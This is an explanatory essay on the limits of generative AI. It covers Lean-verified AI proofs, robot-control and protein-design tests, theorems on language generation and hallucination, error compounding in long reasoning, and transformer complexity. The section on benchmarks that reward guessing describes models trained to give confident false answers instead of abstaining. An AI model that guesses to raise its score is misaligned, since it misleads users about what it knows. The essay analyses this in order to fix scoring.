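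In November, the Xena Project counted computer-checkable proof code with about 45% of the papers, while Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the results. The other results had to be checked without a complete formal proof, and some errors were missed. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and repaired 14 others.

In November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of Lean. No person could read them all, so the proof had to be checked by a program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program, the kernel, checks Lean's logic, and that versions of it exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Claude draws each token from a probability distribution, but the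 result is reliable because the kernel accepts or rejects proofs by fixed rules. The kernel did not help devise the proof.

### Controlling a humanoid robot

In the Artificial Analysis humanoid test, where GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of 100 attempts, the models had practice runs as well as the balance controller to help them. Laurente-Ticong reports that each of the nine models had five practice runs per task, in which it could develop a strategy and save instructions for itself. The scored attempts took place in unfamiliar scenes, where details such as the layout and lighting had changed. With partial credit, Astra averaged 71.0 points out of 100, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 57.5.

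All nine models earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model moved a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. Planning a route is close to what language models do in text and code, and a separate balance controller handled the walking. Grasping depends on contact and fine adjustment, which neither the models nor the controller provided.

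Anthropic found the same dependence on the controller in its own robot tests. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The boundary between model and controller is moving, though. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra can specify exact gripper positions itself, and that it briefly topped a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised robotics models. But the model stops for seconds at a time to think, which is too slow for most robotics work.

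Longer jobs are harder still. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a test from late November with 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and other workplaces. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of the 16 and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 1 when using free-floating grippers. None of the nine models completed any workflow with a realistic simulated robot body.

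### Designing proteins

To design a protein that attaches to a chosen target, scientists need a three-dimensional shape and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. They usually use specialised models such as RFdiffusion. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a general language model designing such proteins through reasoning and code.

In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate shapes that would fit them. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, supplied the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. The research company Onava tested 322 of them in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 were for one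 target and only 1 was for another. RFdiffusion's developers originally reported higher success rates, but these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and on what they count as binding.

This resembles repeated sampling with a verifier, except that each check takes laboratory work. Computer models that take little effort to run therefore did the early selection, and the 10.9% measures the whole process, including this selection.

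Other experiments better isolate the language model's contribution. When it wrote new sequences for known small binding proteins, 75 of 88 designs bound to one target, but only 8 of 59 bound to another. For three new shapes, 14 of 107 designs worked. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect that such models partly reproduce their training data. OpenAI's best evidence against this is a pair of sequences that GPT-6.2 wrote for the same new shape. They differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. Copying would not easily explain this, but it is only one pair.

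| Case | Generator | Search or loop | Check | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Internal OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents exchanging messages | Lean, after the search | Mathematicians chose the problem and redirected agents |
| October manuscripts | Internal OpenAI model | Mostly one agent and one prompt | Complete Lean certificates for 42% of results | OpenAI chose the problems |
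| Humanoid robot | GPT-6.2 Astra, writing code | Practice runs, then acting on what it observed | The simulator | Separate balance controller |
| Protein binders | GPT-6.2, writing code | 322 candidates | Laboratory tests | Specialised models wrote sequences and helped select |

### Are these systems still generative?

On one view, acting is a kind of generation. *Decision Transformer* (2021), by Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues, treats control as sequence prediction. It represents each recorded run as a repeating series of the total reward still to come, the current state and the action taken. A transformer learns to predict the actions. A user then sets a high target reward, and the model generates the actions that would be likely in a run that achieved it.

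In one example from the paper, the training data are random walks on a small network of points, and each step before the goal earns a reward of −1. Few of the walks are efficient, but when the model is asked for the highest possible reward, it can still generate the shortest route without a separate planning method. On this view, a mouse click or a motor command is another element for an autoregressive model to generate, so an agent is as generative as a chatbot.

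The view has a problem when outcomes depend on luck, as Keiran Paster and colleagues pointed out in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). Suppose the recorded runs contain a safe choice that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every run that earned 10 took the gamble, so a model asked for a reward of 10 will gamble, and will earn 1 on average. Its choice matches the winning runs, but the environment determines the payoff. In the formula for an agent's run, the model controls only its own factors.

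A second answer is to call the model generative but not the whole system. The Navier–Stokes proof came from a generator, an organised search and people, with a checker to confirm it, so "generative" describes only one part of the arrangement. The robot-arm experiment supports this answer, because better control software raised Astra's success rate and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. The October results, however, came mostly from one agent and one prompt, so they can be credited mostly to the model.

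RLVR raises a separate objection because it changes the model itself. Under the definitions that Tewari collected, output should resemble the training data, but RLVR rewards correct answers even if they look like nothing people have written. One reply is that the trained model still samples from a distribution. That satisfies a definition based on sampling only if the "data" can include answers the model wrote.

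People have adapted their terms without settling the question. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that operate robots, explains in a footnote that it uses "LLM" for AI agents like Claude, which evolved from language models but now handle other kinds of data. In the protein experiment, the word "generative" covers two different processes. RFdiffusion generates a shape by sampling from a distribution learned from known proteins. GPT-6.2 generates a program, and running the program produces the shape. The same protein design can therefore come from a generative model of proteins or a generative model of text.

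## Must a generative model sometimes produce false or repetitive output?

Lean can reject a false proof, but most questions people ask a language model have no such checker. When answering them, models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that is false or invalid. A model could avoid this by repeating a few safe sentences, but it would lose breadth, the range of valid outputs it can produce. Since 2024, theorists have proved results about when a generator can have both validity and breadth. Separate research examines how often models are wrong, and explains why base models make up facts and why later training hasn't stopped them.

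### Identifying a language and generating from it

In 1967, Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A "language" is any set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all valid Python programs. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a candidate. It "identifies the language in the limit" if, from some point on, its guess is always right. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached that point, and nobody tells it whether a guess is right.

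Gold proved that no learner can do this in general, even for the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages allow it, and few interesting infinite collections do.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set the learner an easier task. The learner must output a string from the hidden language that the adversary hasn't yet shown, and it succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on. They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable because the programs can be numbered. Each language must be infinite, or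 the learner would run out of new strings.

A game with integers, simplified from one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, shows the difference between the two tasks. The hidden set is either all integers or all integers from some negative number up.

The adversary starts with −1, 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards. At some point the learner must guess "from −1 upwards", because that would be the right answer if the adversary counted upwards forever. When it does, the adversary reveals −2 and goes back to counting upwards. The learner must eventually guess "from −2 upwards", and the adversary then reveals −3. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every integer, so the right answer is "all integers", but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

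Generating is easy by comparison. If the largest number so far is 7, the learner can output 8, because every candidate contains it.

Other collections may have no new string that belongs to every remaining candidate, so the general algorithm is more complex. At each step, it considers one more candidate from the list and discards any that conflict with the examples. Of the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies inside all the surviving candidates before it on the list, so each one it keeps lies inside the last. After finitely many steps, the true language is always among those kept. The innermost candidate is then either the true language or a part of it, so any new string from it is valid. The learner never finds out which candidate is the true one, and smaller candidates may keep replacing the innermost one.

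### Why full breadth can be impossible

In the integer game, a learner that always outputs the next larger number never produces a negative one. It could also safely output any skipped number above the smallest one shown so far, but any number below that might not be in the hidden set. If the hidden set has a lowest member, the adversary eventually reveals it, and the learner can then safely output anything in the set. But if the hidden set is all integers, there are always infinitely many negative numbers that the learner can't safely output.

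Narrow output can be of little use. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out that a program outputting "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. Such narrow output is the counterpart of mode collapse in GANs.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a generator can eventually become able to produce every unseen valid string and nothing else. They proved that it cannot when two conditions hold:

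- No learner can identify the languages in the collection in the limit.
- For any string, an algorithm can decide whether the trained generator could ever produce it.

The second condition holds for any generator that produces text token by token with a finite amount of computation for each token. That includes large language models, even ones that call other programs such as a code interpreter. The result applies both when Gold's adversary chooses the examples and when they are drawn at random from the hidden language.

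To see where the conditions come from, suppose a generator in the integer game achieved full breadth without errors, and the lowest number shown so far is −5. Someone could check whether the generator can output −6. If the hidden set starts at −5, the answer will eventually be no. If the hidden set is all integers, repeated checks with each new lowest number will eventually always give yes. The checks would therefore identify the hidden set in the limit, which no learner can do.

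*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) removed the second condition for at least some collections. It also used a weaker requirement for breadth, under which, if the examples stop at some late point, the strings shown so far and everything the generator has produced or would go on to produce must together cover the language. The paper constructed a countable collection of regular languages for which no generator can meet even this requirement. Kalavasis and colleagues also ruled out generators that miss only finitely many valid strings, if the set of strings they can produce eventually stops changing.

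If the learner also sees strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve full breadth without errors for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training.

These impossibility results set no minimum error rate. Under their definition, a generator hallucinates if it gives any false string a probability above zero, and a language model normally gives some probability to every sequence of tokens. So unless a rule such as top-k sampling removes the unlikely tokens, the model has full breadth and hallucinates by definition, even if only one in a trillion of its outputs would be false.

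### How much can a generator cover?

Full breadth is a strict standard, so later work measures the share of the language that a generator covers. With the strings listed in some order, such as from simple to complex, this is the fraction of the first n strings that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that for every countable collection of languages, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still cover at least half of the language. Their earlier guarantee was one eighth. No generator can guarantee more than half, because it gets no credit for strings the adversary has already shown. The two take turns, so the adversary can get to about half of the strings first even if the generator knows the language.

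If the adversary reveals only a part of the language with density α, the generator can cover at least α/2, and again no algorithm can guarantee more.

This is compatible with the impossibility of breadth because the two results measure different things. Breadth concerns what a generator could produce if the examples stopped. The density results count everything it outputs during an endless game in which new examples keep arriving. In the integer game, each time the learner sees a new lowest number, it can make one guess by outputting the number just below it. If the hidden set has a lowest member, there are finitely many new lows, so the learner makes finitely many errors. If the hidden set is all integers, every guess is correct, and when an adversary reveals −1, −3, −5 and so on, the learner outputs −2, −4, −6 and so on.

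Bad data weakens the guarantee. Mehrotra and colleagues allowed the adversary to insert invalid strings and omit valid ones. Generation remains possible for every countable collection if the contaminated share of the examples falls to zero. But if invalid strings keep appearing forever, however rarely, no algorithm can guarantee covering a positive share of the valid strings for every countable collection. They restored the coverage guarantee by assuming that simpler examples tend to come before harder ones, as they do in some training schedules.

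A generator might cover half of a language overall and still produce almost nothing about chemistry. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) place the strings at points in a space and measure the worst coverage in any region that contains many of them. If the space is a line, each possible hidden language has its own best achievable value between 0 and 1/2, and one generator can reach all of these values. In two or more dimensions, where position might reflect both topic and style, there may be no best generator, because doing as well as possible on one language can require doing worse on another. A designer would then have to decide which languages matter more. The results for higher dimensions leave out regions that contain very few valid strings for their size, because coverage there can fail even when the language is known.

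### Where errors buy breadth

Several papers from 2026 drop the requirement that errors eventually stop and require only that the proportion of errors among all outputs approach zero. For example, a generator that errs at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 errors in its first million outputs. The table gives the best known guarantees that hold for every countable collection.

| Task | Errors eventually stop | Errors continue but become ever rarer |
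|---|---|---|
| Adversary reveals the whole language | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Adversary reveals a tenth of the language | 1/20 | 9/10 |
| Each string has a deadline that grows faster than its rank | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each string has a deadline proportional to its rank | 0 | 0 |

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives the results for a partly revealed language. A crude strategy is enough to explain the gain from 1/20 to 9/10. The generator can use its rare risky steps to output all possible strings in order, valid or not, so it eventually outputs every string that the adversary never reveals. If it takes these risks only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, it reaches the hundredth string at step 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

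*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) deals with such delays by counting a string only if it arrives by a deadline, which depends on the string's rank in the language. The paper proves that if errors must eventually stop, an adversary can hold coverage down to zero for some collections of languages, whatever the deadlines. For a long stretch, the adversary shows only examples that fit a smaller language, which makes up a tiny part of the true one. A generator that has to avoid errors stays within the smaller language, and many deadlines pass before the adversary reveals more.

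A generator whose errors become ever rarer can cover half of the language on time if the deadlines grow faster than proportionally to rank. To achieve this when the string of rank i is due by step i², the number of errors must grow faster than the square root of the number of steps. If the deadline is a fixed multiple of the rank, such as 100 × i, such a generator is not guaranteed any coverage.

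Errors matter differently for uncountable collections, whose members cannot be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The collection of all infinite sets of integers is one example. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that for any error rate above zero, some uncountable collection allows generation at that rate but not at any lower one. It also constructs a collection from which a generator can produce valid strings forever but can never guarantee covering a positive share of them, whatever error rate is allowed. For another collection, an adversary can stop a given generator from producing any valid string. There is no simple test for which uncountable collections allow generation. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) gives two that each allow it, although their union does not.

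The limit of one half also depends on the rule against repeating strings. Strauss and colleagues proved that when the adversary reveals the whole language, a generator that may repeat known strings in any fixed share of its outputs can cover all of it and make no errors after some point. It covers the strings it missed by copying them from the examples.

### Why base models make up facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put a number on how often a model must be wrong. They relate generating text to a yes-or-no task, judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random picks from all plausible errors. The language model acts as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible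 errors. They prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × judging error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the errors and rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them more than 10% of the time. If the model is well calibrated, it also generates rejected texts about 10% of the time. Most of these must be errors, because there are few valid texts and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together, the accepted and rejected errors give a generation error rate of at least about 20%, twice the judging error rate of 10%.

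Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would lower the model's log-perplexity, so training favors correcting the imbalance. For example, GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 1,000 training statements about birthdays include 200 about people who appear only once, roughly 20% of further statements would be about people who haven't appeared at all. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to statements about people it has no information on, and the birthdays it gives for them will almost always be wrong.

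Kalai and colleagues make this precise for questions with random, unrelated answers. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, N is the number of examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364. If s is 20% and N is 10 billion, the error rate must be at least 19.3%, minus δ. With only 10,000 examples the correction for sample size is about 0.9, so the formula guarantees nothing. When N is large the bound is nearly tight, since a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s.

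Other hallucinations have a different cause, and better models can avoid them. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word letter by letter in its chain of thought and correctly answered 1. Reasoning would not, however, recover a birthday that was missing from the training data.

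What counts as a hallucination also depends on the theory. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia is therefore a hallucination, even a correct proof of an open problem.

### Abstaining, and tests that reward guessing

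A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, not for all models as is commonly claimed. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can answer only a very narrow range of questions, and its output doesn't match the distribution of human text.

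Post-training could teach models to abstain when they are unsure, but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess the other 40 correctly 10% of the time. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and 64 if it guesses, but guessing also produces 36 false answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth offered partial credit, but could still score an abstention below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

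"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes changing the scoring of existing tests and stating the new rule in each question. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a model that guesses and gets 64 answers right and 36 wrong scores 28, while one that gets 60 right and abstains on the rest scores 60. This argument about incentives shows why developers who optimise for existing tests would end up with models that guess, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from test scoring.

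### Search, checkers and measured errors

None of these theorems shows that a system with search or a verifier must hallucinate. The bound based on facts seen once assumes that the training examples are the model's only source of information, but a model with search can also look up a birthday. The more general inequality still holds for such a system, but it may not guarantee any errors, because the system can tell whether a date is correct. A system that discards answers it can't support may also be badly calibrated, which makes δ large and weakens the bound. However, Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

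The impossibility results about breadth assume that the learner is not told which strings are invalid. In the integer game, a learner that could query a verifier once per step would check −1, then −2, then −3. It would guess "all integers" until the verifier rejected a number, which would show where the set begins. Charikar and Pabbaraju note that such queries make identification possible for a large class of countable collections. But the theorems don't show that a system with a verifier will find the answers it needs, and they don't cover verifiers that make mistakes.

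A real system's error rate has to be measured, and the result depends on whether unanswered questions are included. A model that answers 60 questions correctly, answers 10 incorrectly and abstains on 30 has an error rate of 10% per question, or 14% per answer given. Some of the best-known examples of errors are small demonstrations that don't measure a rate. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and all three gave the wrong title and the wrong year.

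OpenAI withdrew or repaired 2.4% of the manuscripts in its October 2026 mathematics release. This rough error count is a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets an obscure person's birthday wrong, because it includes only errors that someone found and the model worked for hours on each result.

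## Do long chains of generated steps break down?

A model that works on one problem for hours may write millions of tokens, so even a tiny chance of error at each token could add up to almost certain failure. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that this dooms autoregressive language models. A slide from LeCun (2024), a talk at Harvard, shows all possible answers as a branching tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

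P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

According to the slide, this cannot be fixed "without a major redesign". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025 and presented an alternative architecture, JEPA.

### What the formula assumes

The table applies the formula to steps of any size, such as tokens, moves in a puzzle or lines of a calculation.

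| Accuracy per step | 100 flawless steps | 1,000 flawless steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

These figures assume that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

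Fixing errors along the way considerably improves the chance of success. If a system makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. The chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error then rises from 37% to 90%, and the chance for 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. The chance of success still declines exponentially with length, but the system can take ten times as many steps before reaching the same risk of failure.

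In LeCun's argument, an answer that leaves the tree of correct answers can by definition never return, so e should count only the errors that a model never repairs. A chain of thought that contains a wrong sum can still reach the right answer if the model later corrects it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) likewise accepts the algebra and treats whether the two assumptions hold as an empirical question about each system.

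OpenAI's October mathematics release gives a rough idea of how low e can be. The model fully solved about 6% of the problems and wrote an estimated million tokens or more for each result. If one token in 10,000 caused a lasting error, the chance of finishing a million tokens without one would be below 1 in 10⁴³. To succeed even 6% of the time at that length, a model can average only about three lasting errors per million tokens. The model probably made mistakes along the way and repaired most of them.

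### Small gains and longer tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to make a more optimistic point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s, the chance of completing the whole task, set at 50%, a step accuracy of 99% allows tasks of about 69 steps, and 99.9% allows about 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, while the tasks the model can finish become ten times longer. This may help explain why the task lengths measured by the evaluator METR grew quickly while scores on short tests levelled off.

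Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. For example, if "chair" is 12 and "bread" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so failures must come from carrying out the steps.

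All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would have had no errors by then, so accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. After an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. After a history with errors, models made more errors, and making them larger did not help. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It makes some sense for a system trained to continue text plausibly, because a list of wrong totals is more likely to continue with another wrong total. The compounding formula can therefore be too optimistic, since one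 error raises the risk of the next.

Reasoning models did not show this effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success more than plausible continuation, and the models' earlier chains of thought are no longer in the context, so the reasoning starts afresh each turn. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, while telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results. The accuracy measure counts an addition as correct even if it starts from a wrong total, so the experiment shows that old errors stopped causing new ones, but not that the models repaired them.

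The researchers also tested how long a list of words each model could add up when given them all at once, with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one lasting error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. The models date from 2025, and the task is much simpler than real agents' work, where there are many possible actions and a plan can change midway.

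### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Besides errors, another possible obstacle is the fixed number of layers a transformer uses to produce each token. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, so a longer text adds work within each layer without adding sequential stages. Some problems seem to need more sequential stages as the input grows.

Complexity theorists describe such parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when the longest path from input to output does not grow with the input and the number of gates grows at most polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether enough of them are 1. A TC⁰ circuit is like a very large team working in parallel for a fixed number of rounds.

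William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the number of digits the transformer uses in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They expect similar limits for any design as parallel as a transformer, and parallel designs are the ones developers can train at large scale.

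A shell game with five cups is a good example of a serial problem. A ball starts under the cup in position 2, and someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 2. The ball moves to position 5, then to 1, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 2. The obvious method takes one step per swap.

A faster method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements, then 250, and so on, until it reaches the answer in 10 rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds, so the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a transformer's depth is fixed. No transformer can therefore solve the game in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC⁰ equals a class called NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

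### What a chain of thought adds

With a chain of thought, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. Each new token then depends only on the last position and the next swap, so producing it takes a fixed amount of work. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate steps. In the table, n is the length of the input.

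| Intermediate steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | The shell game and every other finite-state machine |
| Proportional to n² | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Varies | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

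A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The shell game has five states, one for each position of the ball. The street problem may need fewer than the n² steps given in the table, which is the number the known construction uses. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found a similar gain for fixed-precision transformers, which could solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

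So the limit in the first row applies to a model that must answer at once, and most current models don't have to. The theorems also leave out several things that matter in practice:

- They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal point this out themselves.
- The positive results use an idealised transformer, with slightly non-standard attention and normalisation.
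- A polynomial number of steps can be far too expensive to run.
- The limits concern inputs of unlimited length. A deep network might handle every shell game that anyone would actually give it.

Real models fall well short of what the theory allows. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so one pass could be enough, but in Sinha and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without a chain of thought. None of the models tested could multiply even two small matrices in one pass, though this takes a fixed number of operations. The need for sequential steps cannot explain either failure. More likely, the models never learned to do these tasks in one pass during training.

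The positive theorems also assume that the model gets every step right. A chain of thought therefore removes one limit but exposes the model to the other, because a longer chain has more steps that the model can get wrong.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple tested how reasoning models cope as puzzles grow. They used four puzzles:

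- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
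- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles, running 25 attempts at each size and checking every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, accuracy fell to almost zero for both. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also puts the limit at roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

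Three other findings were more surprising. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when given the solution procedure, they failed at about the same size as before. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, where three pairs can cross in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They conclude that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

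A constant error rate would not produce so sharp a fall. If a model solves five disks 97% of the time, the compounding formula predicts 78% for eight disks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that does not require reasoning to break down. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which each position draws on the others, build up over the length of a task, and that the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it becomes

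accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If we choose r to give 97% at 31 moves, the formula predicts about 5% at 255 moves, the length of the eight-disk puzzle. The choice of q is only for illustration, but it shows that a gradual build-up of noise can look like a sudden collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well, though with some systematic deviations and one complete failure.

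### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Critics objected that solutions to the largest puzzles did not fit within the models' output limits. At ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution would take about 330,000 tokens, while Claude and DeepSeek had at most 64,000. This is a good reason to ignore the results for the largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the results for more than 12 disks from a revised version. But output limits do not explain the failures at eight disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,550 tokens and the first error typically came around move 40.

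The second objection is that the test was unfair because some of the puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes. In River Crossing, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so every answer to those puzzles counted as a failure. The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which leaves their main finding intact.

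A third objection is that the puzzles measure the wrong thing. For *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the critics asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves. In these preliminary tests, the models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* also argues that a long solution is not necessarily difficult, since each move follows from a simple rule.

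Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. That is a fair point about the Tower of Hanoi, but the result still undermines the broadest reading of their paper. The models could state a correct procedure but could not reliably follow it when writing out hundreds of moves themselves. For someone who only wants the puzzle solved, letting the model run code removes most of the difficulty, as the experiments with 127-step problems showed.

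### Later models and error correction

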